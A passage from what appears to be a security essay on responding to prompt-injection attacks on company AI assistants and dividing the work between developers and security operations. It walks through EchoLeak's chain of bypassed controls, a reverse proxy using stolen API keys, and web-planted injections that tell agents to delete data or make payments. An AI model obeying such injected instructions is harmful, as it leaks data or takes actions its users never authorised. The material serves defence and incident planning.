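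Responders can contain a suspected attack before confirming it if containment causes little disruption. For example, if the assistant is sending a confidential file to an unknown address, that is reason enough to suspend its ability to send for an hour.

### Containing it without shutting everything down

Without the developer's help, the SOC has only crude options. Revoking the assistant's access to the mail system may stop the assistant for the whole company. Disabling the employee's account locks out someone who did nothing wrong, and may not stop the assistant if it uses its own account. Blocking the recipient's domain causes little disruption, but the attacker's next email can name an address on another domain.

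If the developer has provided a switch to turn off `send_mail`, employees can still get their summaries and look up delivery dates while the SOC investigates. A read-only mode also stops the assistant from changing files or saving notes to memory. Code has to enforce both, since the model may not obey an instruction added to the system prompt. The switch should apply to tasks already under way, because an agent halfway through a long job may otherwise keep using the tools it started with.

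A company with runtime hooks may already have most of this, because its security team can publish a policy that refuses every `send_mail` call without waiting for a new product release. An LLM gateway is a cruder control, since it can cut the assistant off from its model, which stops new decisions but not a tool call that the client has already started.

The SOC should copy the evidence before it ends a session, since the application may discard the prompt when the session closes.

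Other employees may have received the same email. Each unread copy can start a new attack when its recipient asks for a summary, even if the attacker does nothing more. Removing those copies is therefore urgent, and is part of containment as well as cleanup.

### Tracing, cleaning up and restoring

The analysts have to trace the attack back to its source and forward to everything it influenced. They search for the sender to find the other recipients, and for the outside address to find other files sent to it. The company also uses the resulting list to determine whom it must notify by law or contract.

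The forward search is harder because the assistant may have copied the instruction. A summary of the mail could carry it into a shared document, a memory note or a request to another agent, and deleting the mail does not remove those copies. A vector database also keeps its own copies of passages, so a document deleted from its folder can still turn up in searches until the software updates the index.

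If the application recorded which session wrote each memory note, the developer can erase only the notes that followed the attack. Otherwise, the safest course is to restore the whole memory to an earlier version, which also erases any legitimate notes written since then. If nobody kept an earlier version, the developer can only read through the notes or erase them all.

Reading functions can be restored first, but sending should stay disabled until a tester has tried the original email and new variants of it against the repaired assistant.

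### Why the SOC is too late for the first act

The call that sent the price list probably took less than a second. In Alshammari and Alsaleh's test, the full system took an average of 2.3 seconds just to raise an alert. Only a check that must finish before the call runs, such as a rule, a hook or the employee's approval, can stop an attack's first action.

A fast SOC can still prevent later ones. Suppose an injection makes the assistant send out 100 files, one every 20 seconds. If the first file leaves at time zero and containment takes effect *T* seconds later, the number of files lost, up to 100, is

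*n* = 1 + ⌊*T*/20⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Apart from the 2.3 seconds, the times below are assumptions.

| Response | Time until sending stops | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| An alert after 2.3 seconds turns off the tool automatically, one second later | 3.3 seconds | 1 |
| The rule runs every five minutes and turns off the tool automatically | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 16 |
| The same rule, but an analyst needs 20 minutes to open the alert and decide | Up to 25 minutes | Up to 76 |
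| The alert waits until the next morning | Hours | 100 |

Automation prevents nearly all of the loss in this example, but it would not have stopped the theft of the price list, which needed only one message. It also acts on false alarms. Alshammari and Alsaleh's full system would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day on 100,000 mostly harmless prompts, and an assistant that switched itself off each time would rarely be available. Automatic containment makes more sense for a precise rule with a mild consequence, such as suspending outgoing mail in one session until the employee responds.

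Containment can be slow to take effect. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, often about an hour after it was issued, even if someone has revoked the permission behind it. The SOC should find out which of its services do this before it has to rely on revocation.

The company can also have its mail server hold the assistant's messages to unfamiliar addresses. With a ten-minute hold, both automatic responses in the table would stop even the first file from leaving, but the analyst who needs twenty minutes would still be too late. Mail administrators can set this up without the developer, as long as the messages pass through the company's server and can be told apart from those that employees write themselves. The hold also delays every legitimate message the assistant sends to a new contact.

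### Which acts can be undone

| Act | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Sending a file or other data outside | No, it can only ask the recipient to delete the data |
| Revealing a password or key | Not the disclosure, but it can replace the secret so that the stolen copy stops working |
| Deleting or overwriting a file | Usually, from a backup or an earlier version |
| Saving a false note in memory | Yes, if someone can find the note, but decisions based on it may stand |
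| Making a payment | Sometimes, if the bank can still stop or reverse it |
| Adding a permission or a forwarding rule | Yes, but not the loss of whatever has already gone out through it |

Approvals and delays are most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse. Developers can also make some actions reversible. For example, if an assistant's delete tool only moves files to a recycle bin, somebody can restore the files after an attacker tricks the assistant into deleting them.

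### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a widely used product that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a demonstration in which the security research team Aim Labs got Copilot to leak internal data by sending one email. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything.

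The attack went through four stages and defeated three controls on the way:

1. An outsider sent an email with instructions that seemed to address its human reader. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model followed the instructions. It put sensitive data into an image address in its answer.
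3. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but its filter did not recognise the form in which the model had written this one.
4. The employee's browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere, and it passed the request, with the data in it, to the researchers' server.

The controls in the last two stages were ordinary code, and they failed because their rules were incomplete. Copilot did have one useful limit, in that it could not send email by itself (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The researchers instead got the data out through the way the answer was displayed.

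Employees would have had little chance of noticing. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the answer's sources. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen at most something like a broken image. A SOC that watched for connections to unfamiliar domains would probably have missed the leak too, because the browser contacted a Microsoft address. The data left as soon as the answer appeared, so analysts had no time to intervene.

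Customers could not have fixed the flaw either. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, though turning Copilot off presumably would have. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the complete fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. A SOC could have used an option like that during the four months between the report and the fix.

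GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public database, gives Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The GCVE entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency, which listed no known exploitation in June 2025. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Since the attack left so few signs on the customer's side, that assurance depends largely on what Microsoft could find in its own records.

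EchoLeak shows that an attacker who studies each of several controls can get past all of them. It is poor evidence of how often such an attack would work today, because Copilot was using GPT-4 at the time and newer models resist injection much better. Aim sells protection against this type of attack, so it has an interest in presenting the flaw as serious, but Microsoft's severity score supports that view.

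### The breach at Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, traces the attack it suffered to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used (Vercel, 2026). Prompt injection played no part in the chain of events that Vercel describes. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. The attackers obtained Context.ai's OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account at another without the password.

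With that access, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings a program loads when it runs. These variables often include database passwords and keys for other services.

Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which protects its value from being read back. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked this way. Customers had to choose this protection for each secret, much as somebody has to label the price list file for its rule to work. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

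Customers could check their activity logs and recent deployments for anything suspicious, but the records of who had read environment variables were in Vercel's own logs. Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched those logs more widely, using further signs of the attack, and found a small number of additional victims, as well as compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to this incident. A first list of victims may therefore be incomplete, and a wider search can also uncover unrelated compromises.

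On 19 April, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application. The compromise potentially affected the tool's hundreds of users across many organisations. A SOC at another organisation could check its own Google accounts for the identifier and revoke the application's permission, without needing an off switch from the developer of any AI product.

Vercel led the response with outside investigators and declared the incident closed on 16 October, 180 days after it had published the identifier. But customers had to finish cleaning up their own systems. Vercel warned them that they had to replace their secrets before deleting a project or account, because a stolen database password would still work after the deletion. Vercel judged the attacker highly sophisticated, partly because they worked so quickly. A company has some interest in describing its attacker that way, but the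 speed is a good reason to plan how to revoke tokens before an attack.

### Stolen keys for Azure OpenAI

Attackers can also misuse a model without attacking the application connected to it. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to generate illicit content. Microsoft found that the keys had been stolen and came from public websites. In December 2024 it sued ten people, accusing them of running the operation as a service for others.

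In a court complaint against the group, which it calls Storm-2139, Microsoft describes a reverse proxy, a server that accepts other people's requests and forwards them to the model with a stolen key attached. The model's provider sees traffic that appears to come from the customer who owns the key. Microsoft alleges that one defendant had a version for Google's cloud service, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. The same method therefore works across providers.

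The key check worked as designed, since the keys were valid and the check established only that the sender had a copy. The service's safety controls must have failed at least some of the time, because the group obtained illicit content. Keys that worked only from the company's own network addresses would have been much less useful to the thieves.

An affected customer could have noticed the theft in its usage figures or its bill, but not in the logs of its own application or LLM gateway, because the attackers' traffic bypassed both.

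Microsoft found the misuse in this case and went to court about five months later. A customer who learns of such a theft can stop the misuse of its own key much sooner by revoking it, although this cannot undo what others have already generated with it. The developer then has to give the application a new key, which takes minutes if the key is in a central store and far longer if programmers have copied it into several programs.

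### Injection attempts in the wild

Attackers and pranksters are already putting injections where AI systems will read them. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a web archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Google looked for phrases typical of injections, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious text, and then had people review the results. Most pages that matched a simple search were harmless discussions of prompt injection, which also cause false alarms in a SOC's logs.

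Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI agents stay away. Google found only a few that tried to steal data, and those were crude. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts for this increase. The search left out most social media and could miss unusual wordings. Because it scanned websites, it also could not find injections sent by email, which matter most to the office assistant.

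In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers are actively using web injections in attacks. In its data, 28.6% of the injections only tried to make a model produce irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data and 6.2% tried to trigger unauthorised payments. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to an attacker's account.

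The two assessments differ partly because Unit 42 grades an injection by its intended effect. It rates a hidden comment with instructions for an AI system to delete its database as critical. Google found similar commands and considered them unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's best example of a real criminal purpose is a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such attempts have worked against a reviewer in use.

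Later reports point towards theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on criminal forums were advertising injection tools, which it called still experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some were offered by subscription. The advertisements do not prove that the tools work, but an attacker who rented a working one would not need to know how to write injections.

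Attackers also try to disrupt investigations. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that put a prompt injection into a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of the code. The injection mentioned nuclear weapons, presumably to make the model refuse. During the confirmation step, an analyst should therefore treat a refusal or an odd answer about a suspicious file as a possible sign of an attack, and examine the file by another method.

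An injection can come from a supplier. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December a developer's agent received an error message written for AI agents while making ordinary queries with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The message asked for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools. Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts.

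The developer supplied none of the information, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did. He traced the text by repeating the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, so a list of trusted sources would have let the message through. His SOC could have blocked the address the agent was supposed to report to, but blocking the cloud service would have stopped his work.

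## Which work belongs to the developer and which to the SOC

The developer who received Alibaba Cloud's message to AI agents traced it himself. Microsoft, as the provider, discovered that somebody was misusing its customers' Azure OpenAI keys. Both times, the work fell to whoever happened to notice. A company can instead decide in advance who limits the office assistant's tools, who sets its thresholds and who watches for stolen keys. Five tests settle most of these questions:

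1. Must somebody stop the act before it happens?
2. Who knows what the user intended?
3. Who can compare events across applications?
4. Can a compromised application be trusted to report on itself?
5. Who bears the cost of errors?

### How the tests work

Only a control that can block the tool call before it runs can keep the price list from leaving, because an alert reaches the analyst after the file has gone. The developer has to build that control, or at least the hook that lets a security team add its own rule. If the harm builds up slowly, as with a false note in the assistant's memory, the SOC has time to find the problem.

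Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user intended. Sending the price list is correct if the employee asked for a new customer to receive it, but theft if the employee asked for a summary. The application has the employee's request while it works, whereas an analyst sees it only afterwards, if the application logged it, and may still have to call the employee. Decisions that depend on intention therefore belong in the product, where code can derive permissions from the request or ask the employee.

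The SOC has the advantage when the evidence is spread across users and systems. The assistant's developer can find a session in which an outsider's mail led to a blocked call. The SOC can also find that the sender wrote to thirty employees and that one of their accounts had a failed sign-in an hour later. A supplier may have an even wider view of its own product, since it can compare customers.

Whether the SOC can trust an application's own records depends on which part of the application the attacker controls. A prompt injection can distort the model's account of what it did, but not the client's log of the tool call. A malicious package inside the client could falsify or disable that log, and the SOC would then need records from systems outside the application. *LLM security*, published by Vectra AI, which sells attack detection, quotes NCSC guidance from August 2026 on what to collect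 while an agent runs. The guidance lists access logs, proxy records and network traffic alongside the agent's own transcripts, and tells organisations to protect the logs from changes and deletion.

Even an uncompromised application can miss attacks. A filter can log what it blocked, but Vectra AI points out that it reveals almost nothing about what it missed. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues more broadly that a component cannot limit its own damage: "The auditor cannot be the author." Mend.io sells independent checks, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is a good reason not to let a model approve its own actions, and not to rely on a second model from the same family, which may have the same weaknesses. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a developer's ordinary code, because that code does not follow instructions injected through an email.

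The remaining test concerns incentives. If the SOC sets the filter on a shop's chatbot, analysts answer for missed attacks, while the sales department loses the customers whom the filter turns away. If the developer decides which events raise alerts, the SOC has to handle the false alarms, which can far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. The product's owner should therefore decide when to block customers, and the SOC should choose which events alert its analysts. Both need error figures from each other to make these decisions well.

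When the tests conflict, the need to stop an irreversible act should usually take priority, because the SOC's wider view does not help once a file has left the organisation. For slower or reversible harm, the wider view and the independence of the records matter more.

### Six threats and their owners

| Threat | Main owner | Supporting owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected content | Developer | SOC | The first harmful call may be irreversible, and the application has the user's request to compare it with. The SOC can find the same text in other inboxes. |
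| Data disclosure | Developer | SOC | Nobody can recall a file from an outsider. The mail server gives the SOC a record that does not depend on the assistant. |
| Excessive permissions | Developer | SOC | The developer knows which tools the task needs, and the product suffers if the limits are too tight. The SOC can check actual permissions against approved ones. |
| Runaway cost | Developer | SOC | Code can stop a loop without judging anyone's intentions. The SOC can investigate whether a stolen key explains the bill. |
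| Stolen credentials | SOC | Developer | A thief can bypass the application, so its controls and logs may be useless. The SOC can compare activity across systems and revoke access. |
| Supplier compromise | SOC | Developer | The compromised part may falsify its own records, and several applications may contain it. The developer has to replace it. |

The developer leads on four of the six threats, mainly because those four end in an action that ordinary code can block. Leading on more threats does not necessarily mean doing more work, since a rule on outgoing mail might take a week to write, whereas the SOC has to watch for stolen credentials every day.

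Limiting how many questions an employee can ask is not enough to prevent runaway cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explains in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, and a failed step may repeat many times. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers that halt abnormal use before it spreads to connected systems. The developer is the best person to set these limits, since a question about a delivery date may need two rounds of tool calls while a legitimate month-end report may need forty. An LLM gateway can also enforce an overall budget.

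The SOC leads the response to stolen credentials, and the developer limits the damage a stolen key can do. Arguably the developer could lead instead, because the developer decides how much a key can do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, argues in the same article that a credential should reach only what it strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke, which reduces the damage considerably. But the Vercel attackers got in through another company's tokens, and the Azure OpenAI keys came from public websites, so the people best placed to notice were not working inside the application.

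#### The servers that neither team runs

Dividing the work between developers and the SOC leaves out the platform team, which runs the servers. Vectra AI splits an LLM application into eight layers. Developers own the model, the prompt, retrieval and the tools. Platform and operations teams own the server that runs the model, the software that distributes its work, and the files the model arrives in. Output handling usually belongs to whichever application team connected it.

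Companies often deploy the operations layers without making anyone responsible for their security, according to Vectra AI. Attackers have exploited some of these layers. On 25 August 2026, the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cyber security agency, had 1,675 entries, and Vectra AI counted ten for software of this kind. Six were for Langflow, a tool for building agents, and two were for LiteLLM, one of the gateways that can supply a SOC with telemetry. CISA set a two-week deadline for fixing a LiteLLM flaw it added in June, and a three-day deadline for a flaw in Ray, which distributes computing work across machines.

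These flaws need ordinary patches, so somebody has to know which versions the company runs. If the company has no platform team, it should explicitly assign this work to the developer. The SOC can check for unpatched servers, but it should not have to find out who owns them during an attack.

A supplier compromise can also move from one team's area to another's. In July 2026, a public hub for models and datasets disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines. The attacker then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Preventing a dataset from running code was the job of the processing software's developers. Once the attacker had credentials, cloud and network records were more useful than that software for tracing the attack.

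### When somebody else built the application

The table lists the owners for an assistant that the company built itself. The same tests lead to different owners if the company rents the assistant or if an employee uses a chatbot on their own initiative.

| Work | Built in-house | Bought assistant | Employee's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what it can do | The company's developer | The supplier builds the limits and the customer's administrator sets them | The company can only restrict the site or its connections to company data |
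| Check what the user meant | The application, with the employee's help | The supplier's application, with the employee's help | The employee |
| Supply records | The developer | The supplier, if the product or contract provides for it | The SOC relies on network, browser and identity records |
| Contain an attack | The SOC, using the developer's switches | The SOC revokes access, and the supplier does the rest | The SOC blocks the site or revokes permissions |
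| Fix the flaw | The developer | The supplier | The chatbot's provider |

When a company buys an assistant, its administrator takes over part of the developer's role. Excessive permissions become largely the administrator's responsibility, because the supplier cannot know whether the company's assistant needs access to the HR folder. Other work must stay with the supplier. During EchoLeak, for example, administrators had no known setting that would prevent the leak without turning Copilot off.

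The supplier and the customer also risk different losses. A supplier that sets one filter for thousands of companies loses little if one company's price list leaks, but may lose many customers if the filter annoys them. The customer can use the contract to make the supplier pay for some failures, or at least provide logs and a fast way to switch off tools. The SOC becomes more important here because a supplier that says nothing happened is reporting on its own product, and the SOC can check that report against independent records from the customer's mail server and identity system.

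When employees use their own chatbots, the company has almost no control inside the product. If an employee pastes in a contract, it is disclosed immediately, and only a browser or network control could have prevented this. Only the employee knows why they did it. The SOC becomes mainly responsible for this risk by default, although it has poor tools for managing it. Offering an approved assistant with a similar function can work better than adding another detection rule, because the people who control its limits, logs and off switch can maintain them.

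A small company may have neither a developer nor a SOC. The retailer in Xie and colleagues' chatbot study relied on a platform for its defences. Such a platform should count as a supplier, and someone at the company still needs to know whom to call.

### Design first, monitoring first or shared policy

The sources that discuss this division broadly agree that models will sometimes fail. They disagree about where to put the most effort.

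#### The case for design

David C and OWASP put system design first. OWASP's advice, quoted by Invicti, is to give up on "a model that cannot be fooled" and design the surrounding system so that the model's failures do no serious damage. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, asks for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do". *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) lists what Wilson means in practice: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson's employer, Exabeam, sells SIEM software, which is not among these controls, so he is not simply recommending his company's product.

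David C treats monitoring as part of the design. Developers should work out how an attacker might corrupt the system and what normal use looks like, and then log enough to tell an attack from normal use. Under the NCSC guidance that Vectra AI quotes, round-the-clock security monitoring should also cover agents' activity, as a form of user activity.

The position assumes that a developer can identify the dangerous acts in advance. Doing so is realistic for the office assistant, because everything it sends passes through `send_mail`, but harder for an agent that writes and runs its own code. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, argues in the ReversingLabs article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour beforehand because the agent produces new behaviour every time it runs. He expects better results from fast feedback that lets a system adapt after each failure,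 and warns that removing an agent's freedom to act also removes its ability to find and repair its own security gaps.

Favouring better detection over stronger prevention seems right for failures that repeat and do little harm each time, such as loops or badly sorted mail. It does not help with the first theft of a price list. A rule about recipients applies to the call however the agent arrived at it, so nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour.

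#### The case for monitoring

Zhang and colleagues call monitoring "the primary barrier" to trustworthy deployment in their abstract. In their introduction, they set aside the models' intrinsic limitations and call the absence of monitoring only "one of the primary barriers", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

They also compare monitoring mainly with better models, testing and guardrails. None of these strictly limits tool calls, so their argument has little bearing on David C's main recommendation. They assume that nobody can give formal guarantees for a language model comparable to those for ordinary software. That may be true, but a guarantee about the surrounding system does not require a guarantee about the model. The proofs for RANDORI, for example, concern what information can pass through the interpreter, whatever the model writes.

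Their case is strongest for threats that can't be detected from a single call. The fourteen they list include model theft through large numbers of ordinary queries, gradual changes in what users ask, and poisoning through a feedback button. A developer can limit the rate of queries, but each query may be harmless. Finding the pattern requires weeks of records, often from many accounts.

#### The case for shared policy

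The Agent Control Standard's supporters want security teams to write rules once and enforce them at runtime on every agent. The OWASP GenAI Security Project bases this on the premise that widespread adoption of agents depends on trust, which requires transparency and control. Surveys of unmanaged use suggest that staff adopt AI tools without waiting for transparency or control, so it is doubtful that adoption currently depends on them. The premise is more persuasive as a view of what companies should demand.

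Shared policy assumes that one rule can work for many agents. A rule such as "No confidential file goes to an unknown outside address" probably can, provided every product labels files and recipients in a compatible way. A rule that depends on the employee's request is much harder to reuse, because a sales assistant and a legal assistant have different reasons to send a contract. Developers still have to place the hooks and pass on accurate information. Shared policy is therefore a good way for the SOC to contribute rules to a product, but it cannot replace the developer's design. The evidence that it reduces attacks is weaker than the evidence for the systems tested on AgentDojo.

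### Does certain failure favour monitoring?

Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring because failures are inevitable. OWASP also treats failures as inevitable but recommends containment. A simple model shows why the inevitability of failures is not enough to choose between the two.

Let *q* be the chance that an injection fools the model. If it does, the first act causes harm *F* and later acts cause harm *L*. Containment prevents a share *c* of all the harm. Monitoring prevents a share *m* of the later harm only, because it cannot stop the first act. Monitoring is then more useful if

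*qmL* > *qc*(*F* + *L*)

The *q* on both sides cancels, so the comparison depends on what happens after the model fails, not on how often it fails. The figures below are assumptions, with the total harm set to 100 in each case.

| Attack | *F* | *L* | *c* | *m* | Harm that containment prevents | Harm that monitoring prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mail with the price list | 100 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 0 |
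| A hundred files, one after another | 1 | 99 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 79 |
| A false memory note that staff rely on for months | 1 | 99 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 50 |

Containment works poorly against the false note because the assistant has to save notes to be useful, and it is hard to write code that distinguishes false notes from true ones. Monitoring is the better investment here, but only if analysts can recognise the false note.

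The model leaves out the cost of each measure and treats the two as separate. In practice, monitoring can also reveal that an update has switched off a containment rule. This is the strongest point in Zhang and colleagues' argument that still holds. The code that enforces limits can be faulty, as it was in EchoLeak, but so can detection rules. For the office assistant, I see no reason to delay logging until the limits are perfect, or to delay the limits until logging is perfect, but the limit on outgoing mail should come first.

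### What OWASP's incident data can show

For its 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with a record of past incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The votes counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' votes.

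Prompt injection would have missed the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the top in the incident record but near the bottom in the vote.

The defence effect is plausible, given how few attacks now succeed against the best models. But a low count can arise in other ways. The number of public records is roughly a product of five quantities:

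records = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share published × share filed as injection

Only the number of records is known. Two invented cases show how little it reveals, assuming that OWASP's classifiers file every published case correctly.

| | Strong defences | Poor logging |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 5,000 |
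| Share noticed | 50% | 1% |
| Share of those published | 20% | 20% |
| Public records | 10 | 10 |

The second case has fifty times as many successful attacks but the same public count. Vulnerability databases do not normally record blocked attempts, so the two cases look the same in them.

Poor logging is worth taking seriously because common telemetry defaults leave out prompts and tool arguments, and EchoLeak would have left a customer very few signs. The result for misinformation also fits, since a person who relies on a wrong answer often discovers the mistake eventually, whereas a thief tries to hide the theft. Some failures may therefore rank higher in the record simply because they are easier to see.

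Companies also keep incidents to themselves. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) cites an October 2026 IRONSCALES survey of 501 US professionals, which found that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. IRONSCALES sells email security products, and "incident" can cover much more than injection. Still, the companies must have noticed these incidents, so if the survey is roughly right, public databases probably miss many events for reasons other than poor logs.

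The databases count flaws as well as attacks. EchoLeak has an entry although Microsoft found no affected customers, while a successful injection against a company's in-house assistant would normally not be listed. An injection that leaks a file could also reasonably be classified as information disclosure. Perhaps few capable attackers have tried yet, which would fit the crude attempts Google found on websites.

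I give some weight to each explanation, but I can't tell from the data how much each deserves. Invicti goes too far when it says that low incident counts mean the defences are working. Mend.io also goes beyond the record when it concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, because a count of incidents does not measure their cost.

The data better supports limiting permissions. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incidents supported that ranking. This suggests that what an application can do accounts for a good deal of actual damage. But the data does not compare companies that have strict limits with companies that have good monitoring, so it cannot show which to spend on first. A company can get more relevant numbers by planting harmless injections in its own assistant and recording how many succeed and how many its SOC notices.

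### Legal duties and their dates

European law assigns some of this work. It does so by legal role, such as the manufacturer of a product or the deployer of an AI system, and not by department. The main dates as of December 2026 are:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act, Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
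| Keep logs for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the remaining rules of the Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly the manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for high-risk AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | Provider and deployer | August 2028 |

#### Reporting vulnerabilities

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has 24 hours to warn its national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Constantin reports that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

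The time allowed starts when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, so any delay in the handover between the SOC and the developer uses up part of it. Suppose a company sells the office assistant to others and its SOC finds an attack on a Friday evening. If the SOC waits until Monday to tell the product team, the company may miss the deadline. The SOC can recognise the exploitation, but the developer has to determine which versions contain the flaw and what customers should do.

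The Act covers products, not how customers deploy them. If an administrator gives a sound product access to an HR folder it doesn't need, the manufacturer does not have to report the resulting risk as a flaw. A company that only uses an assistant it bought does not have the manufacturer's reporting duty, but it should tell the supplier about any flaws it finds. Other laws may require the company to report leaked personal data.

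#### Keeping logs

The AI Act's logging duty depends on what a system is for. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months but left the transparency duty in place. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have mainly given the EU more time.

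An assistant that summarises mail and looks up delivery dates is probably not high-risk. Software that filters job applications generally is, because Annex III covers recruitment. A company could therefore take on new duties by using its office assistant to rank CVs. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use. A deployer can also take them on by selling the system under its own name or substantially modifying it.

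If an assistant is given a new purpose and the SOC isn't told, the SOC may keep its logs for only thirty days when the law requires at least six months. The company's inventory should state what the assistant is for, and a new purpose should trigger a review of its logs, just as a new tool would.
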